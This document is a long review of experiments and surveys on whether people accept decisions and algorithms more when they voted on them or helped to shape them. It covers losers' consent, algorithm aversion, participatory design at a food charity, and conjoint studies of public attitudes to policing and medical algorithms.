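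Marien and Kern surveyed 1,049 people before and after the vote, including residents of a similar neighborhood that had no referendum. On a scale from 0 to 10, trust in the local authorities rose by 0.55 points among voters, but by only 0.11 among residents who could have voted but didn't, and by 0.18 in the other neighborhood. So there is no sign that just having the chance to vote raised trust.

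The researchers conclude that winners drove the increase. This is clearest in people's ratings of how democratically the city was governed, which rose 1.07 points more among winners than among non-voters, while losers barely differed from non-voters. The contrast between winners and losers is weaker for trust. Winners gained 0.49 points more than non-voters, and losers gained 0.36 points more, a difference from non-voters that narrowly missed statistical significance.

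Support for the authorities did not fall significantly among the losers in Mechelen, which gives some support to the idea of losers' consent. Marien and Kern contrast this with a Swedish case in which elected representatives made a contested decision and the losers' support fell and stayed low. But the losers in Mechelen had voted for the city's plan, so they had little reason to blame the city for the result. In a consultation about a chatbot, the losers may well be the people who object most to what its maker wants.

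The referendum also offers little support for the usual explanation of why participation works. Voters' views of its fairness and of their own influence did not explain their increased support. This evidence is weaker than a randomized experiment's, because people chose whether to vote. Trust was also lower in Nekkerspoel than in the comparison neighborhood before the referendum, perhaps because of the quarrel over traffic, so some of the increase may have been a recovery.

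### Losing more than once

People can put up with losing one vote if they expect to win another, but someone with unusual views about how a chatbot should behave might lose every time.

Kern, Marien and Muradova (2024), in *The effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy*, studied repeated losses among 2,146 Irish adults. Participants voted in three mock referendums on real constitutional questions: whether to shorten the wait for a divorce, lower the voting age and remove a passage about women's place in the home. After each vote, the researchers randomly assigned them to hear that the majority had agreed or disagreed with them.

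After the first vote, losers were less willing than winners to accept and comply with the decision, by 1.79 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Willingness fell further among people who had lost before. People also thought the process was less fair the more often they lost. They rated its fairness 5.82 out of 7 on average if they never lost, and 5.62, 5.31 and 5.09 if they lost once, twice and three times. They had all used the same voting process, so the results alone must have changed their view of it. Even so, people who lost every vote rated its fairness well above the midpoint of the scale.

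Losing had less effect on attitudes to the political system. Losing once or twice had no significant effect on satisfaction with Irish democracy or on political trust. People who lost three times scored 0.26 points lower on satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, and 0.70 points lower on trust, on a scale from 0 to 40, than people who never lost. These effects are small, but the votes decided nothing and took place within a single survey. Kern and colleagues could not tell whether it takes three losses to produce these effects or whether even one win would have prevented them.

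Satisfaction with democracy rose slightly even among people who lost three times. Kern and colleagues suggest that taking part may have reminded these people of their chances to vote in Ireland. But everybody in the experiment voted, so there was no comparison group to show whether voting made losing easier to bear.

### An experiment in which everyone lost

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to make losing a decision more acceptable. They recruited 181 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Participants voted on three workplace policies: a $30 minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong preference for domestic job applicants. Whichever way they voted, a results page then announced the opposite decision. The researchers used AI to run the process, but none of the decisions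 concerned rules for an AI system.

Before the vote, an AI interviewer talked with some participants for about 45 minutes about their lives, their work and their views on the three topics.

Some participants also saw an interactive picture of the crowd before they learned the result. It showed the people who had given interviews as small figures, arranged by how strongly a language model predicted each would support the proposal, based on their interviews. Participants had to open three profiles, covering low, medium and high support, and could listen to recordings of those people describing relevant experiences. One participant reconsidered a preference for hiring locals after hearing a healthcare worker talk about staff shortages.

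This gave four groups: 42 people had both the interview and the picture, 48 only the interview, 44 only the picture, and 47 neither.

Among people who had not given an interview, the picture raised trust in the process by 0.71 standard deviations, enough to move someone with median trust to about the top quarter. It also raised their understanding of how the group had reached its decision by 0.77 standard deviations. Their support for the policies hardly changed, so they did not trust the process more simply because the other participants had persuaded them.

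The effect on stated willingness to comply was smaller and less certain, at 0.34 standard deviations with a p-value of .06. If the picture had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear by chance in about one comparison in 17, and the researchers looked at more than a dozen measures. Participants also had no real policy to obey.

The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations. They also said they had learned more about the topic, although the interviewer had only asked for their views. The interview did not significantly change most other measures, including trust and willingness to comply. This resembles the result of the Swedish classroom discussions, which made the process seem fairer but had almost no effect on acceptance.

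The picture also raised trust less among people who had given an interview, by only about 0.18 standard deviations (0.71 minus 0.53), an increase that could easily be chance in groups this small. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people may have felt more invested in the process and so reacted more negatively when the decision went against them.

This is hard to judge because the team did not assign people to interviews at random. People in the interview groups had signed up for a session of about an hour and agreed to share recordings of their voices and return a week later to vote. The team then recruited new people for the other two groups. People willing to talk to a machine for 45 minutes and then return may already be more inclined to feel heard, or more demanding about what happens to their input. The researchers adjusted for age, income, politics and earlier opinions, but couldn't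 adjust for traits they had not measured.

The evidence for the interview's effect on feeling heard is therefore only suggestive. The 0.71 figure for trust is more reliable, because it compares new recruits who saw the picture with those who did not. The smaller effect among interviewed people could come from the interview or from the kind of person who agreed to one. They also saw a slightly different picture, which included their own figure, and some doubted that anyone else had looked at it.

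All four groups voted, so the experiment does not show whether voting alone makes losers more accepting. In follow-up conversations, one participant who had only voted said they had not felt heard at all. Another, who had given an interview, said they would feel heard only if a decision went their way. Several wanted a better explanation for the decision than that most people had supported it.

The picture also misled people. To make every loss believable, the researchers showed profiles whose average support matched the announced result. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage saw a crowd that leaned against it, and opponents saw one that leaned in favor. One participant who had not seen the picture correctly suspected that the process was rigged, while the picture made others trust the same process more. Some participants asked for vote counts and credible oversight, which could have exposed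 the deception.

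## Do people follow an algorithm more when they helped to shape it?

People are more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its results, even slightly. Few experiments have tested whether people follow an algorithm more when they helped to set its general rules, and their results conflict.

Unlike the tax bills in Freetown, the algorithms in these studies mostly give advice, which people can ignore without breaking any rule. The studies are therefore a weak test of obedience, but most record what people did, not only what they said.

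### Vending machines in Tokyo

The most relevant workplace experiment took place at a company that runs drinks vending machines around Tokyo. Kawaguchi (2019), in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, describes an algorithm that chose which products each machine should stock. Every week it updated its estimates of demand from the latest sales and made a new selection. These selections raised revenue in simulations, but workers filled the machines and could disregard the advice.

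The field experiment failed to raise revenue because workers, on average, did not follow the algorithm, according to a summary of the study by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023). The workers had an incentive to increase sales, but they complained, mainly about the extra work.

Kawaguchi also asked workers to predict how well new products would sell, and used their predictions as the algorithm's starting estimates. Workers followed this version more, though HKUST describes the improvement as slight. The change was clearest among the best performers. According to HKUST, they were more likely than their colleagues to ignore advice that left out workers' forecasts, but more likely to follow advice that included them.

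Other evidence on who responded is weaker because it comes from comparing different workers and machines, not from random assignment. Workers with more freedom to make their own decisions followed the algorithm less, but responded more when it used their forecasts. Kawaguchi's 2019 abstract links volatile sales to more conformity with the algorithm, but HKUST's later summary links them to less.

In Thibaut and Walker's terms, the workers had some process control, because they supplied part of the information behind each decision. They had no say in the algorithm's goal. If they had, they might well have asked for fewer recommended changes, since the extra work was what put them off.

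Their influence probably also shrank over the season, because this kind of algorithm relies less on its starting estimates as sales data come in.

Using workers' forecasts also changes the algorithm's advice, so people may follow the advice simply because they agree with it, which is outcome favorability again. Suppose a worker expects a new lemon tea to sell well. The plain algorithm doesn't recommend the tea, but the version that uses the worker's forecast does. The worker stocks it, as they would have done anyway, and the company counts this as following the algorithm.

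Liu and colleagues, whose field study appears in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, found that ride-sharing drivers were less likely to go where an algorithm sent them when its advice contradicted their own experience of a place.

The workers' forecasts may also have improved the vending algorithm's advice, which would have given them a good reason to follow it no matter who had shaped it. In an earlier study of a Tokyo vending machine network, Kawaguchi (2015), in *Essays in industrial economics*, estimated that the choices of the people running it raised expected revenue by 19.6 percent over a baseline, so they evidently knew something about what sells. Kesavan and colleagues found that letting people adjust the forecasts behind an inventory algorithm at an American car-parts chain raised profits by 4.92 percent on average.

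In a cleaner experiment, researchers would ask all the workers for forecasts, use every forecast, and tell only half of the workers that theirs had been used. Both halves would then get equally good advice, equally close to their own opinions, and any difference in how much they followed it would come from knowing that they had contributed.

Even that difference might not come from having a say. Greiner and colleagues, also in the special issue, found that people relied more on an algorithm's price estimates when the researchers said it incorporated human expertise, even though the expertise wasn't their own. Workers in Tokyo may have trusted the algorithm more because it drew on people who knew the machines.

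### Adjusting a forecast by two points

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested a more direct kind of control in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. They had earlier found that people often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it makes smaller mistakes than humans do, and called this algorithm aversion. They now asked whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could correct it.

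Participants predicted how 20 high school students had done on a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. They earned more for accurate predictions. They could rely on their own judgment or use a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentile points on average. If they chose the model, some had to use its forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust each one by up to 10 points.

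Two later experiments used the same design with different tasks. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked people to predict how many bikes a rental scheme would hire out in an hour, and let some of them adjust the model's forecasts by up to 50 bikes. In a 2021 experiment in Germany, students predicted share prices, and some could adjust the algorithm's forecasts by up to €5. The table shows how many people chose to use the algorithm:

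| Task | People in the experiment | Could not change the forecasts | Could adjust them within a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores, in a laboratory (Dietvorst and colleagues) | 288 | 32% | 76% |
| Test scores, online (Dietvorst and colleagues) | 816 | 47% | 70% |
| Bike rentals (Bohlen and colleagues) | 280 | 51% | 74% |
| Share prices | 157 | 44% | 69% |

(Some people in the laboratory, bike and share price experiments were in other groups.)

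The effect is large and consistent, and very little control is enough to produce it. In the online experiment on test scores, 71 percent of people chose the model when they could adjust it by up to 10 points, and 68 percent did when they could adjust it by up to two. Those with the two-point limit adjusted it by only 1.3 points on average.

This is control over single outputs, not a say in the rules. A forecaster who raises one student's predicted score by two points doesn't change the formula that predicts the next student's score. A housing officer who could move an applicant up a few places on the waiting list would have the same kind of control, but no say in how many points a disability should earn.

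Choosing an adjustable model also doesn't necessarily mean accepting the model more. Participants were offered the model plus their own judgment, which many people would prefer even if they thought no better of the model. Comparing their final forecasts with the model's is one way to check. In the laboratory, people who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 points ended up closer to them than people who had to take the model or leave it. Online, a 10-point allowance made no detectable difference. More people used the model, but they then changed its forecasts enough to cancel out much of the gain. With limits of five or two points, final forecasts did end up closer to the model's.

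Dietvorst and colleagues also found that this kind of control makes people more willing to use another person's forecasts. Letting people adjust an earlier participant's forecasts by up to five points raised the share who used them from 21 to 41 percent, compared with a rise from 46 to 69 percent for an algorithm's forecasts. People apparently like being able to correct any adviser they expect to make mistakes.

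The researchers' third experiment, with 818 people, comes closer to testing the claim about acceptance. For 10 forecasts, some participants could adjust the model and others had to use it unchanged. Everyone then chose a method for 10 more forecasts. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30 percent chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12 percent of the others.

So a little control may make people more willing to give it up later. But people who had to use the model unchanged had made no forecasts of their own, so they had received no feedback on how badly they forecast. They may have turned the model down because they still overestimated their own ability. The people with control may have learned to doubt their own judgment rather than to trust the model.

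Adjusting the model's forecasts also tends to make them somewhat less accurate. In the first round of that experiment, forecasts that people could adjust freely were worse than the model's own. People with some control still did better overall in the first two experiments, because many of those without control rejected the model and relied on their own much worse guesses.

Bohlen and colleagues tested whether an explanation could replace control. They showed some participants graphs of how the model used temperature, time of day and other factors, and 64 percent of them chose the model, compared with 60 percent of those who saw no graphs. That difference could easily be due to chance. They estimate that they would have needed about 1,300 people to reliably detect an effect as small as the one they saw on accuracy. Participants also saw the graphs only once and may not have studied them.

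### Choosing the formula

Some experiments have let people change how an algorithm works instead of what it produces. In the experiment with German students, the algorithm predicted share prices from four factors, and a third group could choose how much weight it gave to one of them, investors' mood. In this group, 58 percent chose the algorithm, compared with 44 percent of those with no control. With only about 50 students in each group, this difference could be due to chance. The students also knew that investors' mood had only a moderate effect on prices, so they had little reason to care about its weight. The result is too uncertain to show that control over a formula has no effect, or less effect than control over results.

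In *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) compared the two kinds of control directly. They use "process control" to mean a say in how a system is built, which is broader than Thibaut and Walker's control over information. People were more willing to use a model if they could choose its training method, but not if they could choose which facts it used. Giving people control over both the process and the results worked no better than giving them either one alone.

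Most people know far more about what affects the outcome than about machine learning, so it is hard to see why choosing a training method should matter more than choosing the facts. The difference may be due to chance. The researchers ran their studies on two websites that recruit paid participants, and had difficulty reproducing results. Cheng's later full paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (which shares its main title with Dietvorst and colleagues' article), reports that the experiments only partly confirmed the earlier finding about control over results.

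Business forecasting offers some further support. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites research in which people who could choose a forecasting model and its settings were more satisfied and made fewer changes to the forecasts afterwards. However, people are often good at avoiding the worst models, even if they don't find the best one, so they may have made fewer changes because the forecasts needed fewer.

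In all these cases, people set up a tool for their own use, and nobody else was bound by their choice. But people disagree about public rules, and most don't get exactly what they asked for.

### A charity builds its own algorithm

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, worked with people who had to share an algorithm. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers take it to organizations such as shelters and food pantries. Its dispatchers decided where each donation went, sometimes more than 100 times a day. They often chose what was convenient, and 20 percent of the recipient organizations received 70 percent of the donations.

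An algorithm could share food more evenly, but volunteers might then have to drive further. To decide how it should weigh distance against need, the researchers asked donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and the charity's staff to help build it.

Each participant looked at pairs of possible recipients and said which should get a donation. Software used these answers to estimate how much weight the person gave to distance, local poverty, the time since the last donation and other factors. Participants could also set the weights by hand and then choose the version that represented them better.

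For every donation, each of these personal models ranked all the possible recipients, and the algorithm combined the rankings with a voting method called the Borda rule. With three recipients, a model's first choice gets two points, its second choice one and its last choice none. Suppose a volunteer's model ranks a nearby church first, a food pantry second and a distant shelter third, while a donor's model ranks the pantry first, the shelter second and the church third. The church gets two points, the pantry three and the shelter one, so the pantry comes top, and the volunteer loses this decision despite having helped to make the rule. A dispatcher would see the ranking, with some explanation of it, and make the final choice.

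In interviews afterwards, participants said they trusted the algorithm and found it fair. They also felt more sympathy for the charity and the difficult choices it had to make. When the researchers tested the algorithm on records of past donations, it spread food more evenly than the dispatchers had, without increasing the distances.

The project showed that ordinary people can build such a system, but it is weak evidence that building it made them accept it. Only 23 people took part, and 15 completed all the individual sessions, including two of the six donors. The participants had all volunteered, and all but one were white. The project had no comparison group that got the same algorithm without helping to build it, so participants may have approved of the algorithm because its results were even, or because they already liked the charity. The algorithm was also tested on old records, which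 can't show whether dispatchers would follow its advice.

The people who ate the food had the most to lose from a bad rule, but they took no part. The researchers reasoned that these people knew little about how the deliveries worked, and relied on staff at the recipient organizations to represent them.

*Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019), by some of the same researchers, reports a laboratory experiment in which an algorithm divided goods among people. Making the algorithm's standards clear did not by itself make the division seem fairer. Explaining the result made it seem fairer in some cases and less fair in others. Letting people change the division made it seem fairer in all cases.

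The researchers give several reasons for this. Participants could move goods to where they were more useful, which improved the outcome. Participants also learned how hard it was to do better, and they liked having humans involved in the final decision. The second reason is the most interesting for losers' consent, because someone who has tried and failed to find a better division has less reason to resent the original. But the experiment measured perceived fairness, and participants again controlled a result, not the rule that produced it.

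Boston developed an algorithm to set school start times, partly to reduce racial disparities, but the community objected, and the city never adopted it. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues blame the developers for overlooking what mattered to the people affected. San Francisco's school district later used software that let policymakers explore thousands of nearly optimal schedules and discuss the trade-offs. The district adopted a new schedule, which saves $5 million a year, and Lian and colleagues report in the special issue that stakeholders were more satisfied. But the two cities differ in many ways, and policymakers explored the schedules in San Francisco, not families. Families may have accepted the new schedule because it suited them better.

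### Getting used to it

People may also follow an algorithm more because they have got used to it. Familiarity can't explain the main result on adjustable forecasts, because participants chose whether to use the model before they had any experience of it. But it could explain some of the goodwill at 412 Food Rescue, where participants worked on the algorithm in several sessions over a year.

An experiment at a large online education company in China shows that people can use an algorithm more without having a say in it. *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?*, an article from the Chinese University of Hong Kong's business school, describes a tool that matched prospective students with teachers for trial classes. The company's sales staff used it for only about 20 percent of prospective students and tended to avoid it for the most promising ones.

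*How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption* (Cao) describes an experiment that divided 171 employees into three groups for three weeks. One group had to use an algorithm to book teachers, another could not use it, and the third could choose. Employees in the first group could no longer see a list of teachers and could only press a button to have the algorithm book one.

After the experiment, employees who had been forced to use the tool were more likely to keep using it. Those whose sales had improved most with it used it most afterwards, including for promising students. Habit alone should not depend on sales results, so it seems more likely that they kept using the tool because they had learned that it worked.

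A company therefore can't credit consultation with every rise in use that follows it. Employees who help to design a tool usually also try it out, and they may keep using it because it turned out to be good. The results don't show that forcing people works better than consulting them, since no group had a say in how the tool worked.

People may find it harder to get used to being subject to an algorithm than to using one. In a 2023 experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, researchers told American workers that either an algorithm or a staff member had decided which of two tasks they would get. One task paid $3 and the other $1, although the work was identical. Several days later, what appeared to be a different employer asked 1,502 of them whether governments should use algorithms for decisions such as granting parole and allocating food stamps.

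Having an algorithm assign their task made no difference to their answers, whether or not they got the task they wanted. But they were less satisfied with the assignment and put in less effort than people whose task a human had chosen. This was one brief job, and years under an algorithmic manager might have a different effect. People may also see little connection between a bad assignment on a website and how a government should decide on parole.

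The way an algorithm manages people may matter too. Kyung's *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker?* reports a randomized field experiment in which a more collaborative form of algorithmic control raised gig workers' earnings and made their work more rewarding in itself. But collaborating with an algorithm on a job is different from helping to write its rules, and higher earnings could also make workers more content.

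Information did change opinions on Mechanical Turk. Workers who read mostly positive comments from experts about AI became slightly more supportive of its use in government, and the effect was still there days later. People who help to build an algorithm also learn a lot about it. The participants at 412 Food Rescue learned more about how algorithms work and how inconsistent the human dispatchers had been, which might have led them to accept the algorithm even if someone else had chosen all the weights.

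## Does the public accept an algorithm more when affected people helped to design it?

The public probably accepts an algorithm a little more when affected people helped to design it. In two German survey experiments, people were more likely to choose an algorithm for a public service if stakeholders had helped to develop it. But they gave stakeholder involvement less weight than transparency, and much less than how well the algorithm worked.

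The donors and volunteers at 412 Food Rescue judged an algorithm they had helped to build. Most people affected by a public algorithm will at best read that others had a say in it. They don't get to give their own views or learn how hard the choices are, so reading this can make them more accepting only by changing what they believe about the algorithm or the people behind it.

### Two burglary predictors, or neither

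In *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception*, König, Felfeli and colleagues (2022) asked Germans to choose between algorithms that help the police predict burglaries. They recruited about 600 people for the first study and 2,661 for the second from an online panel that matched the population by gender, age and region. In the second study, some participants instead chose between algorithms that predict skin cancer.

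Each participant made ten choices. Each time, they saw two versions of the algorithm and could pick either one or say they would rather have none. The versions differed in four features:

| Feature | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder involvement | None | Stakeholders give their opinions | Stakeholders are asked to consent to its use |
| Transparency | Only the software company knows how it works | The police also know roughly how it works | Independent experts test it thoroughly |
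| Burglaries it predicts | 5 in 100 | 10 in 100 | 15 in 100 |
| Yearly cost per household | €6 | €12 | €18 |

The middle level of involvement is voice. The highest level comes close to decision control, but it covers whether the police use the algorithm, not how it works.

This is a conjoint experiment, a method that market researchers developed for products such as chocolate bars. If asked whether consultation and accuracy are important, most people will say that both are. Making them choose between a consulted algorithm and a more accurate one shows which they care about more. People also find it harder to give the answer that sounds best, because several features change at once.

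### Turning choices into an exchange rate

The analysis gives each feature a score, which economists call its utility, and adds the scores up for each algorithm. The starting point is an algorithm with no involvement and no transparency that predicts 5 burglaries in 100 and costs €6. It scores zero. The statistical model then assumes that the probability of choosing algorithm A, when the alternatives are algorithm B and no algorithm, is

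e^(score of A) ÷ [e^(score of A) + e^(score of B) + e^(score of no algorithm)]

where e is about 2.718. A computer finds the scores that best fit the choices people actually made.

In the first study, each additional percentage point of burglaries predicted added about 0.15 to an algorithm's score. If two algorithms differ only by that one point, the model predicts that about 54 percent of people who pick one of them will pick the better one.

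Dividing any other feature's score by 0.15 converts it to percentage points. A feature that added 0.45 would be worth three points, and an algorithm with it would beat an otherwise identical one by about 61 percent to 39. Letting the police know roughly how the algorithm works was worth about 4.5 points, a score of nearly 0.7.

Involvement also made people significantly more likely to choose an algorithm, but König and colleagues report that it mattered less than transparency. In the second study, transparency was worth roughly four points when the algorithms caught 5 to 15 percent of cases, and a little over six when they caught 85 to 95 percent. Involvement was therefore worth roughly these amounts at most.

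With a ceiling of four points, people would prefer an algorithm that predicts 10 burglaries in 100 without stakeholder involvement to one that predicts 5 with it. They also did not require involvement before accepting an algorithm. On average, they preferred no algorithm to one that predicted only 5 percent of burglaries and had no safeguards. At 10 percent they preferred the algorithm, even if nobody outside the software company had any say in it or knew how it worked.

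König and colleagues tested two rival predictions. One, from research on procedural justice, was that people would value involvement and transparency more than effectiveness. The other, from research on democratic government, was that people would care mostly about results. Their findings fit the second prediction better.

The German studies are weaker evidence against procedural justice than they look. Tyler's theory is about whether people accept decisions, not whether they prefer a fair algorithm to an effective one. Participants in these studies chose a tool for the police but received no decision that they could accept or reject. Someone can favor an algorithm designed with public consultation when answering a survey and still be furious when it sends a patrol car down their street every night.

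### Opinions and consent

König and colleagues found no evidence that asking stakeholders for their consent made an algorithm more attractive than asking for their opinions. If outsiders really see no difference, a company or a police force could make its algorithm just as attractive to the public by asking only for opinions, without giving up any control.

But the same thing happened with transparency. Participants valued thorough testing by independent experts no more than the police having a general idea of how their own software works, although these are very different safeguards. They may have noticed whether a safeguard was there without thinking about how strong it was. König and colleagues suggest that people's opinions about algorithms may rest largely on rules of thumb.

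People with a personal stake seem to look more closely. The students in the 1990 experiment on work goals did care whether their opinion could still change anything.

It is also unclear why people valued involvement. They may think those affected deserve a say, or they may expect involvement to produce a better algorithm. Scholars often recommend stakeholder involvement as a way to reduce bias, and participants were told how many burglaries each algorithm predicted but not how biased it was. A participant could therefore choose the algorithm designed with stakeholders because it seemed less likely to unfairly target poor neighborhoods. To separate the two reasons, researchers could also state each algorithm's bias and see whether people still prefer the one designed with stakeholders.

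"Stakeholder" is a broad word too. It could mean the residents of a heavily policed district, but also police officers or shopkeepers who want more patrols.

### How small is a small gain?

König and colleagues conclude that people will give up involvement and transparency for "small effectiveness gains". The gain is small in absolute terms, at four percentage points, but an algorithm that predicts 9 burglaries in 100 instead of 5 is 80 percent more effective.

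For skin cancer detection, people valued transparency at six percentage points, which means they would accept six more missed cancers in every 100 to have it. By the study's figures, they would choose a transparent algorithm that catches 85 percent of cancers over an opaque one that catches 90 percent. Involvement was worth less to them, but people who would give up even two or three points for it care at least somewhat about how an algorithm is made.

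The claim that effectiveness dominates also depends on which versions the researchers offered. The versions differed in effectiveness by up to 10 percentage points, which is worth 1.5 on the utility scale. If they had differed by only two points, effectiveness could have added at most 0.3, and transparency would have seemed to dominate. The exchange rate depends less on this choice, so it is more reliable.

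Even the rate at which participants traded accuracy for consultation needs caution, because they had no clear idea of what a good algorithm looks like. Participants choosing between skin cancer algorithms that missed 85 to 95 percent of cancers were no more inclined to reject them all than those who saw algorithms that missed only 5 to 15 percent. Telling people that human experts predict only about 2 percent of burglaries also made no difference to their choices. Participants probably compared the two columns in front of them and picked the one with the better numbers, rather than carefully weighing undetected tumors against consultation.

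Other research suggests that a survey's results depend partly on how it describes accuracy. *Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children's Social Care* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025) compares two earlier experiments on medical diagnosis. Accuracy had the largest effect in one, but human involvement and explanations mattered more in the other, which described accuracy only in phrases such as "somewhat better" than a doctor. A precise number may attract more attention than a vague phrase, and the German studies gave effectiveness as a number but involvement as a phrase.

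Averages can also hide a minority who care intensely. Bogiatzis-Gibbons notes that this is a known criticism of conjoint experiments, because a few people with strong preferences can move the average as much as many people with weak ones. König and colleagues looked for differences by age, gender, personality, knowledge of algorithms and fear of technology, and found no consistent pattern. They did not compare people the police often stop with people the police never stop, where a difference seems most likely.

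### Passing a test that nobody marked

In an American experiment, reported in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) told workers on Mechanical Turk that the site was trying out an algorithm to decide who earns a "Masters" qualification, and gave each worker their own result. The qualification gives workers access to exclusive tasks that often pay more, so most would like it.

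Workers first read how the algorithm had been developed and how often it made mistakes for different groups. The biased version misjudged 10.7 percent of women but only 2.6 percent of men, and it made very few mistakes about white workers. In the unbiased version, the error rates were nearly the same across groups. Workers then entered their identification number, supposedly so that the algorithm could look up their work history, and learned whether they had passed. There was actually no algorithm, and the researchers explained at the end that they had assigned passes and fails at random.

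The analysis covered 579 workers, who rated the algorithm's fairness on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who failed rated it 1.03 points lower than those who passed. Bias against groups lowered ratings by 0.40 points. Workers who passed therefore tended to rate a biased algorithm about 0.6 points higher than workers who failed rated an unbiased one.

This is the same outcome favorability effect seen in the Swedish and Irish votes. It appeared among workers who had expected to fail as well as those who had expected to pass, so disappointment alone does not explain it.

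Wang and colleagues also varied four features of what they called the development procedure: whether the organization published details of the algorithm, who built it (the organization's own computer scientists, those scientists with other staff, or an outside company), whether it learned from data or followed rules written by experts, and whether staff reviewed its decisions. On average, none of these features significantly changed fairness ratings, and together they explained less than 1 percent of the variation.

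The experiment never tested participation in design, so it can't show whether participation matters. In every version, the designers were staff, experts or contractors. No version said that Mechanical Turk workers, whom the algorithm would judge, had helped to write the rules.

The experiment suggests that the designers' identity might matter when an algorithm is biased. Bias lowered an algorithm's ratings most when an outside company had built it. The drop was about one point smaller when the organization had built the algorithm itself, which in some versions was enough to eliminate it. Publishing details made bias lower ratings more, perhaps because people trusted the error rates more or thought that the organization should have noticed them.

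So people may pay little attention to who built an algorithm until they find something wrong with it. If participation works the same way, it would do little to increase acceptance of an algorithm that seems fine but might soften the reaction to one with a visible flaw. This is speculative, because the researchers looked at ten such combinations and none involved affected people.

### An appeal is easier to want than a say in the rules

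In Britain, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) studied features that matter once an algorithm is in use. In *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, they asked each of 2,143 people to choose first between systems for issuing work visas, and then between systems for issuing local parking permits.

They analyzed the choices more simply than König and colleagues did. The computer assigned every feature at random, so systems with and without an appeal were similar, on average, in all other features. If people choose 55 percent of the systems with an appeal and 45 percent of those without one, an appeal raises a system's chance of being chosen by 10 percentage points.

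Accuracy and cost had the largest effects. People also preferred systems that allowed appeals, explained how the algorithm worked and kept personal data private, and they liked a visa system less if a private company had developed the algorithm. The last result should concern AI companies, because consulting the public would not change who developed the algorithm.

More human involvement in decisions generally increased acceptance too, but the effect was small. It unexpectedly reversed when officials had a lot of freedom to judge who needed a parking permit. In that case, people preferred the algorithm to make at least three quarters of the decision, perhaps because they worried about favoritism.

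Horvath and colleagues found little sign that human involvement made people more tolerant of systems that were expensive, inaccurate or secretive. The one clear exception was in the parking system that gave officials little freedom, where people minded a high price less when officials did more of the work. This should discourage anyone who expects public consultation to make up for a poor algorithm, though consultation might work differently from involving officials.

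People can easily imagine needing to appeal if the system refused their own application. A say in the design usually goes to somebody else, and people find it much harder to imagine how a stranger's comments on the weights would help them.

Recent American evidence fits this. In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, Haim and Yogev (2025) asked 1,213 adults to judge government proposals to use algorithms, which varied in nine respects. The researchers expected stakeholder engagement to make an algorithm more acceptable. The features they single out as important for public support are explanations of decisions, advance notice, a chance of a hearing, and human supervision, all of which protect individuals in their own cases. Stakeholder engagement may still have had some effect, but it evidently wasn't among the features that mattered most.

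The kind of decision also mattered more than any feature of the algorithm to how fair and acceptable people thought it was, while accuracy mattered most to how efficient they thought it would be. Accuracy may therefore matter less when a survey asks what is acceptable than when it asks people to pick the better of two products, as the German survey did.

Few other experiments from 2025 and 2026 vary public participation in designing an AI system. In Bogiatzis-Gibbons's planned experiment on software that flags children at risk of harm, British adults will weigh mistakes against transparency and social workers' freedom to overrule the software. The experiment doesn't cover whether parents or social workers helped to design the software.

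This gap matters because opinion may have shifted. Wang and colleagues collected their data in early 2019 and Horvath and colleagues in December 2019, and the German studies appeared in 2022. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two waves of a survey and finds that people have become less accepting of AI since then. A more suspicious public might care more about who had a say in an algorithm, but might also be quicker to dismiss consultation as public relations.

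### Does it take a real decision to make people care?

One objection is that people choosing between imaginary burglary predictors have nothing to lose, so they pick the one with the better numbers. If an algorithm had cut off their benefits, they might want to know who wrote the rules and why nobody asked people like them.

König and colleagues note that people seem to care more about transparency when an algorithm has harmed them. Procedural justice theory predicts this, they add, because people examine a process most closely when they dislike its result. Their survey also presented the algorithms as useful tools for preventing burglary or detecting cancer. That would encourage people to see themselves as beneficiaries, and someone who expected to be a suspect might choose differently.

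Hypothetical questions can exaggerate how much people care. Bogiatzis-Gibbons points out that people regularly overstate what they would pay for something when they don't have to pay, and some evidence suggests that they do this more for public goods. Consultation is somewhat like a public good, and people can support it in a survey without having to pay for it. However, some evidence suggests that conjoint experiments capture real preferences reasonably well. In research on immigration, the features that swayed people in a survey had similar effects when people voted on real applications. But voting on somebody else's application is different from having an algorithm reject your own.

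The Mechanical Turk experiment offers a better test, since its participants thought the result was real. If losing makes people care more about process, then transparency, human review and who built the algorithm should have mattered more to workers who failed than to workers who passed. Wang and colleagues found no such significant difference. One difference just missed statistical significance. Failing lowered fairness ratings by a further 0.42 points when staff had reviewed the decision, which is the opposite of what we would expect if human review consoled people who failed.

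This doesn't settle the matter, because the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect, and missing out on a qualification is a mild disappointment compared with losing a visa or custody of a child. People who lose out might also care about participation even if they don't care about transparency, because learning that people like them helped to write the rules is different from learning that the rules were published online.

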